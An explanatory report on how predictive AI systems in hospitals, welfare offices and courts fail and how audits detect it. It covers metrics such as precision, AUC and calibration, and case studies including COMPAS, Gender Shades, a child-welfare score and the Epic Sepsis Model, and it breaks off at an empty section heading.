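# How AI systems fail in health care, welfare and humanitarian work, and how audits find the failures

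## What an audit of an AI system is and how to read its numbers

Hospitals, welfare offices and aid agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to make decisions about people or to prepare those decisions for staff. Predictive systems calculate a score from information such as a patient's vital signs or a family's case file, and a nurse or caseworker uses the score to choose whom to see first. Generative systems write text, such as a summary of a consultation or a reply to someone who has asked a chatbot about chest pain. Both kinds go wrong, and an audit is a structured way of finding out how, how often and for whom.

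Health care, welfare and humanitarian aid usually meet all three conditions that make a setting sensitive. The first is that errors do serious harm, and some do much more harm than others. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of surgery for an ovarian tumour. Failing to send a woman with cancer for the more extensive operation typically does more harm than sending a woman whose tumour is benign.

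The people affected can also rarely refuse or appeal, whereas a shopper can ignore a recommendation she dislikes. A patient may never learn that a model scored her, and a claimant who objects to being scored may have no other way to get the benefit. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026), which draws on a decade of audit work at the organisation Eticas, describes this as common across the Global South, where such systems often score vulnerable people who can do little to defend themselves.

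The records are also incomplete. A model learns from what clinics and offices have written down, and they have written the least about the people who have had the least contact with them. It is hard to tell from a clinic's data whether a family that never reached the clinic was ever ill.

### What counts as an audit

A failure mode is a recurring way in which a system goes wrong under identifiable conditions. An alarm that stays silent for one dying patient has made an error, but an alarm that stays silent whenever the oxygen reading is missing has a failure mode. *Holding artificial intelligence to account* (The Lancet Digital Health, 2022) similarly uses the term to mean an AI's propensity to fail recurrently in certain conditions. The distinction matters because a hospital can act on a failure mode by testing for the condition, warning staff about it or switching the system off when it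 arises.

An audit is a structured examination of a specific system, or of its management, against stated criteria, with documented findings. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines it similarly, and its *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) add that the process must be independent. When an organisation audits itself, though, the guidelines recommend only that auditors be independent of the function they examine, where practicable.

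Other writers define an audit more narrowly. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) excludes impact assessments, which organisations mostly carry out on themselves, on the grounds that an audit should end in a verdict such as pass or fail. It also excludes outside scrutiny by people without formal access to the system. Galdon Clavell and Magaard exclude investigative journalism, but *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) counts journalists as auditors. It seems more sensible to define an audit by its method than by the auditor's profession, so a newsroom that tests a named system against stated criteria and documents the results has done an audit.

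The more important difference is between auditing how a system behaves and auditing how an organisation manages it. An auditor of behaviour feeds cases to the system, or compares its past outputs with what happened to people. An auditor of management checks whether someone is responsible for the system, whether staff log incidents and whether anyone reviews the log. A hospital can pass a management audit even if its model misses half of its sickest patients. Galdon Clavell and Magaard point out that certification under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, covers governance and paperwork but not the behaviour of any deployed system.

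Even audits of behaviour often don't cover the whole system. The model calculates the score, but the system also includes the threshold at which an alarm sounds, the screen that displays it and the nurse who is supposed to respond. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, cite a 2025 count in which 57.3% of the measures for responsible AI target the model and only 3% target the full system. They also screened 4,259 documents for audits that cover more than the model and kept 58. About two thirds of those propose or conceptualise an approach rather than apply an existing one.

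### Who pays, who opens the door, who publishes

Auditors come in three types, and the money is the quickest way to tell them apart.

| Type of audit | Who pays | Who grants access | Who decides on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-party | The organisation that builds or runs the system | The same organisation, usually in full | The same organisation |
| Second-party | Someone with a stake in the system: its developer, a buyer or a funder | Whoever holds the system, within the terms of a contract | Usually whoever commissioned the audit |
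| Third-party | Someone with no such stake, such as a public budget, a research grant or a newsroom | The law, for a regulator; often nobody, for everyone else | Usually the auditor |

Sources define these labels differently, so a reader should check what a company means when it announces a "third-party audit". ISO counts certification firms as third parties, though their clients normally pay them. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) reserves the term for organisations with no contract with the developer and treats hired consultancies as second parties. The table follows this stricter usage, so a certifier paid by the developer counts as a second-party auditor. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) uses the terms more loosely and sensibly concludes from the confusion that one should look at the actual arrangements of each audit.

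First-party auditors know the system best, but Verma, Padh and Thelisson note in *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) that outsiders rarely see their results and tend not to believe them. Hired auditors have a reason to be lenient if they want another contract. Raji and colleagues add that a company can distort even honest work if it controls how the findings are released. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes remedies aimed at the largest AI developers, including compulsory disclosure of financial ties, standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and cooling-off periods for people who move between industry and auditing.

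Whether an audit is published deserves more attention. If the commissioner can withhold the findings, the patients or claimants the system scores may learn nothing from them, and the next hospital to buy the system may not either. Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that publication, more than regulation, turns an audit into accountability. Eticas takes on commissioned audits itself, so the criticism applies to an arrangement it has worked under.

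### Three levels of access

The lowest level of access, called black-box access, lets an auditor send queries to the system and read its answers. The auditor can test how the system treats chosen cases, for example by submitting the same patient twice with only the postcode changed and checking whether the score differs. Cen and Alur value this kind of evidence because it comes from the system under audit, and because auditors can test situations that have not yet arisen. But Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) observe in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs and cannot separate the model from any filters around it, and that a developer who knows the test cases can tune the answers to them. Queries alone also cannot show how often the system is wrong about real patients, because invented patients have no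 outcomes to check the answers against.

For this, the auditor needs records of what the system predicted for each person and what then happened. Nearly all the measures below require such records. They show that a system fails and for whom, but seldom why. They also have the gaps described above, so the error rate leaves out anyone missing from the files.

Code and training data help explain why a system behaves as it does. An auditor who has them can see which groups the developers' data left out, and can identify the target variable, the recorded outcome that the model learned to predict, which may differ from what its users care about. Cen and Alur explain that this level of access doesn't include everything the other levels provide. The same training data can produce many different models, depending on choices made during development and even on random starting values. Those models may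 differ in accuracy and fairness, so an auditor with the code still has to run the finished model.

How much access auditors need is in dispute. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) conclude from simulated audits that it depends on the question the audit is trying to answer. In practice, more independent auditors tend to have less access. In *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) write that, typically, internal teams can see the whole system, regulators and trusted outside auditors can see at least part of it, and independent researchers and civil society can only send it queries.

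### One ward, four numbers

A hypothetical ward treats 10,000 patients in a year, of whom 200 deteriorate badly. A predictive system gives every patient a risk score and flags those above a threshold. It flags 1,000 patients, including 140 of the 200 who deteriorated.

| | Deteriorated | Did not deteriorate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |
| Not flagged | 60 | 8,940 | 9,000 |
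| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The detection rate is the share of true cases that the system flags, here 140 out of 200, or 70%. Medical papers call it sensitivity, and computer scientists call it recall. The other 60 patients are missed cases. Precision, or positive predictive value, is the share of flagged patients who are true cases, here 140 out of 1,000, or 14%. So a nurse who answers every alarm will find a deteriorating patient about one time in seven.

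A system whose alarms are right 14% of the time is not necessarily bad, because a nurse who picked patients at random would find a true case only 2% of the time. Whether about six false alarms for each true one is acceptable depends on what staff do after an alarm, since a transfer to intensive care takes far more resources than a five-minute check. Van Calster and colleagues recommend using this kind of judgement to set the threshold. For example, acting on any risk of 10% or more means accepting up to nine false alarms per true case.

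Plain accuracy, the share of all patients whom the system classified correctly, can be misleading. Here it is 9,080 out of 10,000, or 90.8%, but a system that never flagged anybody would score higher, at 98%.

Precision also depends on how common the condition is. Suppose the same system is used in a sicker ward, where 1,000 of the 10,000 patients deteriorate. If it still catches 70% of them and still raises a false alarm for just under 9% of the others, it flags about 1,490 patients, 700 of them correctly. Its precision rises from 14% to 47% only because more patients deteriorate there. Likewise, precision falls when a hospital buys a tool that its developer tested on sicker patients than its own.

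The threshold matters just as much. If the first ward lowers it so that the system flags 2,000 patients and catches 170 of the 200, the detection rate rises to 85% but precision falls to 8.5%. Readers need both figures and the threshold to judge the system.

### Why a high AUC can hide a bad alarm

Developers often report neither figure and instead give the AUC ("area under the curve"). This is the probability that the model gave a randomly chosen patient who deteriorated a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who did not. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1.

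The ward has 200 × 9,800 such pairs, nearly two million, and the AUC is the share of them in the right order. It measures ranking across the whole list and gives almost no information about what happens at the one cutoff where the alarm sounds.

In an extreme case, a model might rank 4 of the 200 deteriorating patients first, then 996 patients who stay well, then the other 196 who deteriorate, then everybody else. Only about a tenth of the pairs are in the wrong order, so the AUC is 0.90, a figure many developers would advertise. But if the ward flags the top 1,000 patients, it catches only 4 of the 200 who deteriorate. Another list with the same AUC could catch 196. Real models seldom produce such a list, but an auditor who has only the AUC cannot rule it out.

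Van Calster and colleagues show that dividing every predicted risk by 100 leaves the order of the patients, and therefore the AUC, unchanged. But a ward that acts at a risk of 10% would then get no alarms, because no predicted risk could exceed 1%.

The AUC does not rise just because an event is rare. If the number of well patients doubles and the spread of scores stays the same, the correctly and wrongly ordered pairs both double, so the AUC does not change. Precision, however, falls when events are rare. Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that the AUC is inflated for rare events because the model gets credit for ranking a great many people who were never at risk. Van Calster and colleagues reject the wider claim that the AUC misleads for rare events, and they are right on the statistics. Both sides agree that a hospital cannot decide whether to use a model from its AUC alone.

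### Calibration and disparity ratios

Calibration is how closely predicted risks match observed frequencies. If a well-calibrated model gives each of 500 patients a 10% risk of deteriorating, about 50 of them should deteriorate. A quick check is to add up the predicted risks and compare the total with the number of patients who deteriorated. If the total for a ward is 400 and 200 patients deteriorated, the model overstates risk by a factor of two on average.

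A model can rank patients well but be poorly calibrated, or the reverse. Dividing every risk by 100 leaves the model's ranking unchanged but makes its calibration very poor. A model that gives all 10,000 patients a risk of 2% is exactly right on average but doesn't rank them at all. How much calibration matters depends on how staff use the score. Uniformly overstating risk changes nothing on a ward that always attends to the patients with the 1,000 highest scores, but it causes many extra alarms on a ward that acts whenever the risk reaches 10%. Auditors also check calibration separately for each group, because an average can hide risks that are too high for one group and too low for another.

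Auditors usually compare groups using the disparity ratio, which is a rate for one group divided by the same rate for a comparison group or for the whole population. Suppose 100 of the ward's 200 deteriorating patients were men and 100 were women, and the system caught 80 of the men and 60 of the women. The women's detection rate divided by the men's is 0.75, which is outside the target band of 0.8 to 1.25 that Galdon Clavell and Magaard use.

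Dividing the women's rate by the rate for the whole ward, 70%, gives a ratio of 0.86, which is inside the band. Using missed cases instead, 40% for women against 30% overall, gives 1.33, which is outside it again. The patients and the system are the same in all three results. An auditor who wants the system to pass can probably find a measure that it passes, which is a strong reason to require auditors to name the rate and the comparison group before looking at the data. *Fairness gaps persist in clinical AI metrics*, a summary of a 2026 review in The Lancet Digital Health, reports that many fairness measures lack a clear definition and that no single measure is enough.

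A ratio outside the band is a reason to look closer, but sometimes the difference is justified. If patients over 80 deteriorate twice as often as other patients, a good system will flag them more often too. In small groups, a few cases can also change a rate substantially. If only 10 women had deteriorated and the system had caught 6, their detection rate would still be 60%, but catching two more would have matched the men's rate.

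## 2016 to 2020: Audits find scores that are unequal or predict the wrong thing

The best-known early audit of a risk score comes from the criminal courts, but its arithmetic also applies to scores used in hospitals and welfare offices. Many American judges and probation officers see a score that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. ProPublica's *Machine Bias*, a news investigation from May 2016, describes such scores as increasingly common in decisions about whom to set free. The reporters tested COMPAS, one of the most popular scores, sold by the company Northpointe, and concluded that it was biased against black defendants.

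### The COMPAS audit and the developer's reply

The reporters had no access to the COMPAS formula, but they used Florida's open-records law to obtain the scores of all 18,610 people whom Broward County had scored in 2013 and 2014. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains that they kept the 11,757 people scored before trial and matched them, by name and date of birth, to public criminal records up to April 2016. In a random sample of 400 cases, 3.75% of the matches were wrong. The reporters counted people as reoffenders if they were arrested for a new offence within two years, excluding traffic tickets and some minor municipal violations.

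COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10. ProPublica counted defendants who scored 5 or above as flagged, because Northpointe's guide stated that supervision agencies take more interest in medium and high scores than in low ones. The main comparison covers 7,214 defendants with two years of records. The counts for black and white defendants, and the rates calculated from them, are below.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
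|---|---|---|
| Reoffended, flagged | 1,369 | 505 |
| Reoffended, not flagged | 532 | 461 |
| Did not reoffend, flagged | 805 | 349 |
| Did not reoffend, not flagged | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| Detection rate | 72% | 52% |
| False-positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |

The base rate is the share of the group who reoffended. The false-positive rate is the share of people who did not reoffend whom the score flagged. It was nearly twice as high for black defendants as for white defendants, which was ProPublica's main charge. The opposite mistake was more common among white defendants. 48% of white reoffenders had received a low score, compared with 28% of black reoffenders. An auditor who looked only at ranking would have missed these differences, because the concordance, a close relative of the AUC, was 62.5% for white defendants and 62.3% for black defendants.

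Northpointe, later renamed equivant, answered with a 37-page critique. *Response to ProPublica*, the company's web summary, "unequivocally rejects" the conclusion of racial bias. The company's main defence rested on the last row of the table, which shows that a flagged defendant was about equally likely to reoffend whatever his or her race. This property is called predictive parity. The flag was slightly more often right for black defendants.

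The company also objected that the reporters had inflated the false-positive rate by grouping medium scores with high ones. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* answers that flagging only the high scores made the disparity worse. Black defendants who did not reoffend were then three times as likely to be flagged as their white counterparts. The reporters conceded one error in a separate analysis, overlapping time intervals for four people, but it did not change the results.

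The score was unequal for men and women by Northpointe's own standard. Among defendants rated high risk, 61.2% of the men and 47.5% of the women reoffended within two years, so the same rating meant a lower risk for a woman. Northpointe sold a separate test for women, which Broward County did not use.

Some of the audit's other findings are less secure. In a regression that adjusted for criminal history, age, gender and later reoffending, black defendants were still 45% more likely to get a higher score. But the regression grouped age into only three bands, and age was the strongest predictor of a higher score. If black defendants were younger than white ones within a band, some of the effect of age would show up as an effect of race.

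Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited*, found an important error in the two-year samples, which a growing number of fairness researchers had reused. An error of this kind, which gives a sample too many reoffenders, inflates the base rate and precision but hardly changes the false-positive rate, which is calculated only from people who did not reoffend.

On the central point, ProPublica and the company both calculated correctly, but they measured different things. A judge who sees a high score wants to know how likely the defendant is to reoffend, which is what precision measures. The false-positive rate measures how likely the score is to flag someone who will not reoffend, and this matters more to a defendant in that position. In a general reply to the company, ProPublica quoted a man who thought the score might be unbiased "from the perspective of the sentencer" and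 still biased from the defendant's.

### Why the error rates cannot all match

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that when groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect risk score cannot satisfy both the judge, who needs a high-risk rating to be equally reliable for every group, and the defendant, who wants the false positive and false negative rates to be the same for every group.

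Suppose that a share p of a group of N people reoffends, and that the score has a detection rate D and a precision V. The score then correctly flags D × pN people. A precision of V means that for every V correct flags there are 1 − V false ones, so the number of false flags is D × pN × (1 − V)/V. The group contains (1 − p)N people who did not reoffend. Dividing the false flags by this number gives the false-positive rate F:

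F = p/(1 − p) × (1 − V)/V × D

The equation no longer depends on the size of the group. It relates precision, the detection rate and the false-positive rate to the base rate, which a score's designers don't control. If two groups have the same precision and detection rate but different base rates, their false-positive rates must differ.

For example, a score could have a detection rate and a precision of 60% each in two groups of 1,000 people, one with a base rate of 50% and the other with a base rate of 40%.

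| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 500 | 400 |
| Correctly flagged | 300 | 240 |
| Falsely flagged | 200 | 160 |
| Do not reoffend | 500 | 600 |
| False-positive rate | 40% | 27% |

A designer could raise the false-positive rate in group B to 40%, which means 240 false flags, but the score's precision or detection rate would also have to change. If the score still flagged 240 reoffenders, its precision would fall to 50%. To keep precision at 60%, it would have to flag 360 of the 400 reoffenders, a detection rate of 90%.

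The formula allows one exception, a score with 100% precision. The middle term is then zero, so the false-positive rate is zero in both groups, whatever their base rates. Such a score could still miss people who reoffend, and a low score would then be less reliable in the group with the higher reoffending rate. Low scores would be equally reliable in both groups only if the score missed nobody, which would require perfect prediction.

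Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for the scores themselves, before anyone picks a threshold. They considered three fairness conditions: calibration within each group, equal average scores across the two groups for true cases, and the same for non-cases.

If a score is calibrated, the predicted risks in a group add up to the number of true cases, so the average score equals the base rate p. Call the average score x for cases and y for non-cases. Then p = px + (1 − p)y, which rearranges to y/(1 − x) = p/(1 − p). The other two conditions require x and y to be the same for both groups, so the base rates must also be equal. The only exception is perfect prediction, where x = 1 and y = 0. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if the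 base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. The result applies to human judgement as well as software.

Chouldechova is right that predictive parity with unequal base rates leads directly to a gap in error rates, but the base rates alone did not make the gap in COMPAS as large as it was, so they do not fully excuse the tool. The false-positive rate for black defendants was 1.91 times the rate for white defendants. Applying the formula to the counts above splits this ratio into three factors: 1.63 from the base rates, 1.38 from the higher detection rate for black defendants, and 0.85 from the slightly higher precision for black defendants, which lowers the ratio.

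Which measure to relax depends on what happens to the people the score flags. Chouldechova studied policies under which flagged people receive a harsher penalty, so mistakes harm those who are falsely flagged. If a flag brings help, such as a place in a care programme, the people harmed are those who should have been flagged but weren't. A benefits office may use a flag to start an investigation, which is closer to the first case. Amsterdam faced the same trade-off between measures when it later tried to build a fair score for welfare applicants.

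All of these calculations also assume that the recorded outcome accurately measures reoffending. COMPAS's critics and defenders both used new arrests, which are not the same as new crimes. If police arrest black people more readily for the same conduct, then the 51% base rate partly reflects policing, and comparing error rates would not reveal this. Canadian researchers whom ProPublica cites had raised this possibility about another risk score in 2013.

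### Gender Shades tests face analysis from outside

The COMPAS audit was possible because Florida's public records contained both the scores and what happened afterwards. Auditors of commercial software usually have neither, so for *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) built a test set with known answers and submitted it to three commercial services that label a face as male or female.

Buolamwini and Gebru point out that the same problem arises in medicine, with software for detecting skin cancer. Nobody can measure how accurate the software is on dark skin unless someone has labelled the test images by skin type. In two existing test sets of faces, 79.6% and 86.2% of the people had lighter skin, so a service could do very well overall and still fail on darker faces.

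Buolamwini and Gebru therefore collected the official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose these countries to get a range of skin types and a high share of women. Three annotators labelled the photographs, and a dermatologist gave the definitive skin type on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale that doctors use. In April and May 2017, Buolamwini and Gebru ran the photographs through services from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. The table gives the error rates.

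| Service | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

Splitting the results by gender alone or skin color alone would have understated the problem. Microsoft's error rate was 10.7% for women and 12.9% for darker-skinned people, but about twice as high for darker-skinned women.

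Buolamwini and Gebru define the error rate as one minus precision, but their figures are consistent only if it is the share of each group that the service mislabelled. In the South African photographs, for example, Microsoft's service made no mistakes on men. Every face it labelled female was therefore a woman's, so its precision for darker women must have been 100%, but the paper gives 76.2%. That figure is really the detection rate, and the paper appears to have swapped the names of the two measures. The main finding still holds, because most readers would take an error rate to mean the share of women mislabelled.

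Buolamwini and Gebru analysed the 437 South African photographs separately to check whether poorer image quality in the African photographs explained the errors. The photographs from Rwanda and Senegal varied more in pose and lighting, while the South African ones were of high and consistent quality and showed people with a wide range of skin types. The pattern was the same in the South African photographs, with error rates for darker women between 23.8% and 36.0%. The researchers also expected everyday pictures to produce more errors than posed official portraits.

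They could not establish the cause from outside, because none of the companies had described its training data. Skin colour may not have been the whole explanation, since it can go together with facial shapes or styles of appearance that were rare in the training data.

In December 2017, the auditors sent the companies a version of the paper that did not name them, and in February 2018 they published it with the names. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018. All three companies had released new versions within seven months of the original audit, and their error rates for darker women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. IBM improved the least and still mislabelled about 17% of darker women.

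Raji and Buolamwini also tested two companies that the first audit had not named. Amazon's service mislabelled 31.37% of darker women, and the service of a smaller company, Kairos, mislabelled 22.50%. This suggests that being named in public pushed companies to act. The evidence would be stronger if someone had also tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, because nobody knows how much they had improved on their own. The companies had not received the test photographs, so they could not have trained their software on them.

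### A care score that predicted cost

In the face audit, the auditors set the right answers themselves. A hospital usually has to train and test its scores on whatever outcomes it recorded, and sometimes those are the wrong outcomes to predict.

American health systems use commercial scores to find patients with complex needs and offer them extra help. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) audited one widely used score, which affected millions of people. The score predicted the cost of a patient's future care. Insurers and hospitals already record costs, and sick people tend to cost more. But access to care is unequal, and health systems spend less on Black patients than on White patients with the same needs.

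Two hypothetical patients have equally severe diabetes and heart disease. One sees specialists regularly, and her care costs $12,000 a year. The other lives far from a clinic and skips appointments, so her care costs $7,000. A model that predicts cost will rank the second patient lower. Perfect prediction would remove the trade-off in the COMPAS dispute, but here it would reproduce the inequality exactly.

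Obermeyer and colleagues compared how ill Black and White patients with the same score were, using signs of uncontrolled illness. If the score measured need, the two groups should have been about equally sick, but the Black patients were considerably sicker. An auditor who compared the scores only with later costs might have found nothing wrong.

Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

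The manufacturer responded very differently from Northpointe. According to Chicago Booth, the company confirmed the finding on a national data set of more than 3.5 million patients, then worked with the researchers on a new target that combined a patient's predicted cost with their predicted number of active chronic conditions. Chicago Booth reports that this reduced the bias by 86% on one measure, while Public Health Post's *Race and Algorithms* gives 84%. Both figures describe a gap in the data and do not show how many more Black patients later received help.

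Auditors can anticipate a wrong target variable wherever people with the same need leave different traces in the records. To test for it, they can find a separate measure of what users care about and compare groups at equal scores. This test still depends on records. If doctors also diagnose a smaller share of illnesses in Black patients than in white patients, the true gap was wider than the one Obermeyer and colleagues measured.

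### An unpublished audit of a child-welfare model

Around the same time, auditors at Eticas found that a system that scored children was predicting the wrong thing. They delivered their report in March 2020, but the institutions that commissioned it never published it. Galdon Clavell and Magaard disclosed the main findings six years later. They don't name the commissioning institution or the country, which is in the southern part of Latin America, because the auditors had signed a confidentiality agreement.

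This account is therefore the auditor's own, and no outsider can check it against the full report. The ministry has not published a reply. When the government announced the system, Eticas warned publicly that it would end up detecting poverty, so the auditors had a view before they started. But they had far better access than ProPublica or Buolamwini and Gebru, because they worked for the ministry responsible for family policy and could analyse the data behind the model. An international institution that had funded the system prompted the audit.

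The system was meant to find children whose rights were at risk. It combined 280 variables about each child and the child's parents, siblings, household and surroundings. The data covered 3.9 million children and came from seven administrative sources, including the census, school records, criminal records and the child protection agency's own files. Every month the system produced priority lists for local childhood offices in pilot municipalities. It suggested an alert for children in the top 5% of estimated risk.

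No register records whether someone has violated a child's rights, so the model had to predict a substitute. The substitute chosen from five candidates was a child's entry into a protection programme that involved separation from the family. According to Galdon Clavell and Magaard, it was chosen because the model could predict it best, rather than because it was closest to the harm.

Entry into such a programme is a poor target for prediction, because many children suffer serious abuse or neglect without ever entering one. The programme may have no places, a judge may decide otherwise, or the agency may never hear of the child. The model learned which children resembled the agency's past cases. Staff received the result as a measure of a child's vulnerability, and the auditors recommended telling every user what it predicted.

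The fault is harder to fix in child protection than in the care score. Cost can be checked against signs of illness in hospital records, but a child protection agency has no similar evidence about families it has never met.

### What an AUC of 0.94 meant for caseworkers

The developers reported a high AUC of 0.94. But at the threshold the system used, it gave alerts for only 73% of the children whom the authorities separated from their families.

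Separation was rare, at about 3 in every 1,000 children. The following counts, for a hypothetical population of 100,000 children, are calculated from this figure, the detection rate and the 5% alert threshold. They do not appear in the auditors' account.

| | Separated | Not separated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 219 | 4,781 | 5,000 |
| No alert | 81 | 94,919 | 95,000 |
| Total | 300 | 99,700 | 100,000 |

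The system would catch 219 of the children who were later separated and miss 81. Its precision would be about 4.4%, or about 22 false alerts for every correct one. That is still nearly fifteen times better than picking children at random. A cautious office might find it useful for deciding whom to visit first, but it would be a terrible basis for assuming that a particular family is dangerous.

Galdon Clavell and Magaard worry most about the children without an alert. A caseworker who has heard that the model is "94 percent accurate" may not look further into those children's cases. This would usually be right for any one child, since fewer than 1 in 1,000 of them were later separated, but those few make up more than a quarter of all separations. The auditors recommended telling caseworkers the detection rate instead of the AUC. It would have been better to give them the precision as well.

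Even these figures measure success by the wrong target, which is whether children were separated from their families. Some of the 4,781 "false" alerts may concern children who badly needed help but stayed with their families. The 300 also leave out some seriously harmed children, so the system's real detection rate for harm is unknown.

### Disparities that survived the removal of a variable

The auditors then compared how often the model predicted high risk for different groups of children. The ratio rose with age, from 0.77 for children up to 3 years old to 1.8 for those aged 14 to 17. Predicted risk also rose as parents' education and municipal income fell, which the auditors took as confirmation that the model was detecting poverty.

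The developers deliberately left indigenous status out of the model, but indigenous children still received higher predictions than other children, with ratios of 1.0 and 0.78. If indigenous families are poorer on average or live in poorer municipalities, income and schooling, which are among the model's 280 variables, can provide much of the same information. Leaving out indigenous status also made the disparity harder to monitor, so Galdon Clavell and Magaard recommend recording indigenous and migrant status solely for evaluation.

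The model had the opposite problem with migrant children. It predicted high risk for children with national citizenship 1.62 times as often as for foreign children, but foreign children were not necessarily safer. Many migrant children had no national identification number and were probably underrepresented in the records, so the model had the least information about a group that may well have been at greater risk.

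Some of the largest differences concerned families. The model used 40 variables about mothers and only 15 about fathers. Children were 2.2 times as likely to receive a high-risk prediction when the model had information about the mother, but only 0.35 times as likely when it had information about the father. Children with a relative who had passed through the child protection agency were almost nine times as likely to receive a high-risk prediction. Such a history may reflect real danger, but one contact with the agency may also make the whole family more likely to attract its attention again.

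All these ratios compare predictions, not errors, and the account gives no base rate, detection rate or precision for any group of children. The ratios therefore don't show that the model was wrong more often about indigenous children or teenagers. The auditors recommended that the ministry analyse the model's effectiveness for each group.

### Scoring children who were absent from the training data

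The clearest defect could be found without a fairness measure. Every month, the system scored 16- and 17-year-olds and children with no information about their parents, although the developers had excluded both groups from training and testing.

This is out-of-scope scoring, a failure in which an organisation applies a model to kinds of people its developers left out of the data. The scores may be reasonable, but there is no evidence either way, and a caseworker can't tell from a priority list which scores are untested. The auditors calculated their ratios on the test data, so if those data contained no 16- or 17-year-olds, the figure of 1.8 for "ages 14 to 17" can only describe children aged 14 and 15.

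An auditor who has access to the rules for selecting the training data and the list of people being scored can find this failure fairly easily by comparing the two. Finding it from outside is almost impossible, because a query with an invented 17-year-old would return an ordinary-looking number.

The model also relied heavily on very rare entries. Records showed maternal substance abuse for only 0.3% of children and maternal mental disability for almost none, but the model gave both large weights. The auditors recommended removing such variables from the statistical model and handling them with explicit rules, including reserved places for intervention. They also wanted tests of whether the model worked when moved from one area to another.

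Galdon Clavell and Magaard do not know whether the ministry adopted any of this. Eticas assumes that the system is still scoring children.

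## 2020 to 2022: Hospitals test prediction tools on their own patients

In the early 2020s, researchers began using hospital records to test commercial prediction tools that were already running on their wards. A hospital usually finds out within days whether a patient deteriorated, so it can check a tool's score against the outcome, whereas a child protection agency may never learn which of the children it overlooked came to harm. The researchers mainly used external validation, which tests a model on people and places whose data were not used to build it.

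### Michigan tests the Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a severe inflammatory response to infection that stops organs from working properly. About one in three patients who die in American hospitals has it, according to Malcom's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, an article from the University of Michigan's health system. Early treatment saves lives, but doctors often can't be sure a patient has sepsis while it is developing. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large American supplier of patient-record software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis. Epic had 170 customers using it in hundreds of hospitals by 2021.

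That year, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at Michigan published what they described as the first independent validation of the model. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* (2021) reports that the team reviewed about 38,500 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019, and that sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them (7%). The model's AUC was 0.63, not far above the 0.5 of random guessing. Epic's documents gave 0.76 to 0.83.

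At the threshold Michigan used, the model raised an alert for 18% of patients and caught 33% of the sepsis cases, with a precision of 12%. These rates imply about 840 cases found, 1,710 missed and 6,100 false alarms. The model did better than chance, since alerts for a random 18% of patients would have caught about 18% of the cases. But it added little to what staff already knew. The researchers wrote that it identified "only 7% of patients with sepsis who were missed by a clinician".

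### Epic's reply and the dispute over when sepsis begins

Epic objected that the analysis ignored the tuning a hospital should do before switching the model on. It said that Michigan's threshold was relatively low, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and that a higher threshold would give ward doctors and nurses fewer false alarms.

Raising the threshold would have reduced the false alarms, but the model would still have missed at least 67% of the sepsis cases, because a higher threshold cannot flag more patients. The AUC would have been 0.63 at any threshold. Michigan's threshold was also within the range that Epic suggested.

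Epic also denied that the model was secret. Hospital administrators could see the full formula on their own systems, and customers could find accuracy figures on a company website. This access helped hospitals that had already bought the software but was less useful to outside researchers. The United States introduced disclosure rules for such tools only later.

The more important disagreement was about what counts as sepsis. According to Malcom, Epic's developers identified cases from billing codes and dated the start of sepsis to the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Singh objected that hospitals and departments bill differently and that clinicians miss cases. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of the federal health agencies and removed scores the model produced after a clinician had acted.

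Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at 10:00 and orders antibiotics, and the patient's score jumps at 10:15. An evaluation that includes the later score counts it as a correct prediction, but the doctor learns nothing new from the alert. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides defined the onset and timing of sepsis differently. That description is generous to Epic, because hospitals buy an alarm to learn about patients whom nobody has treated yet, and Michigan's definition comes much closer to testing whether the alarm does this.

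### Later tests and a second version

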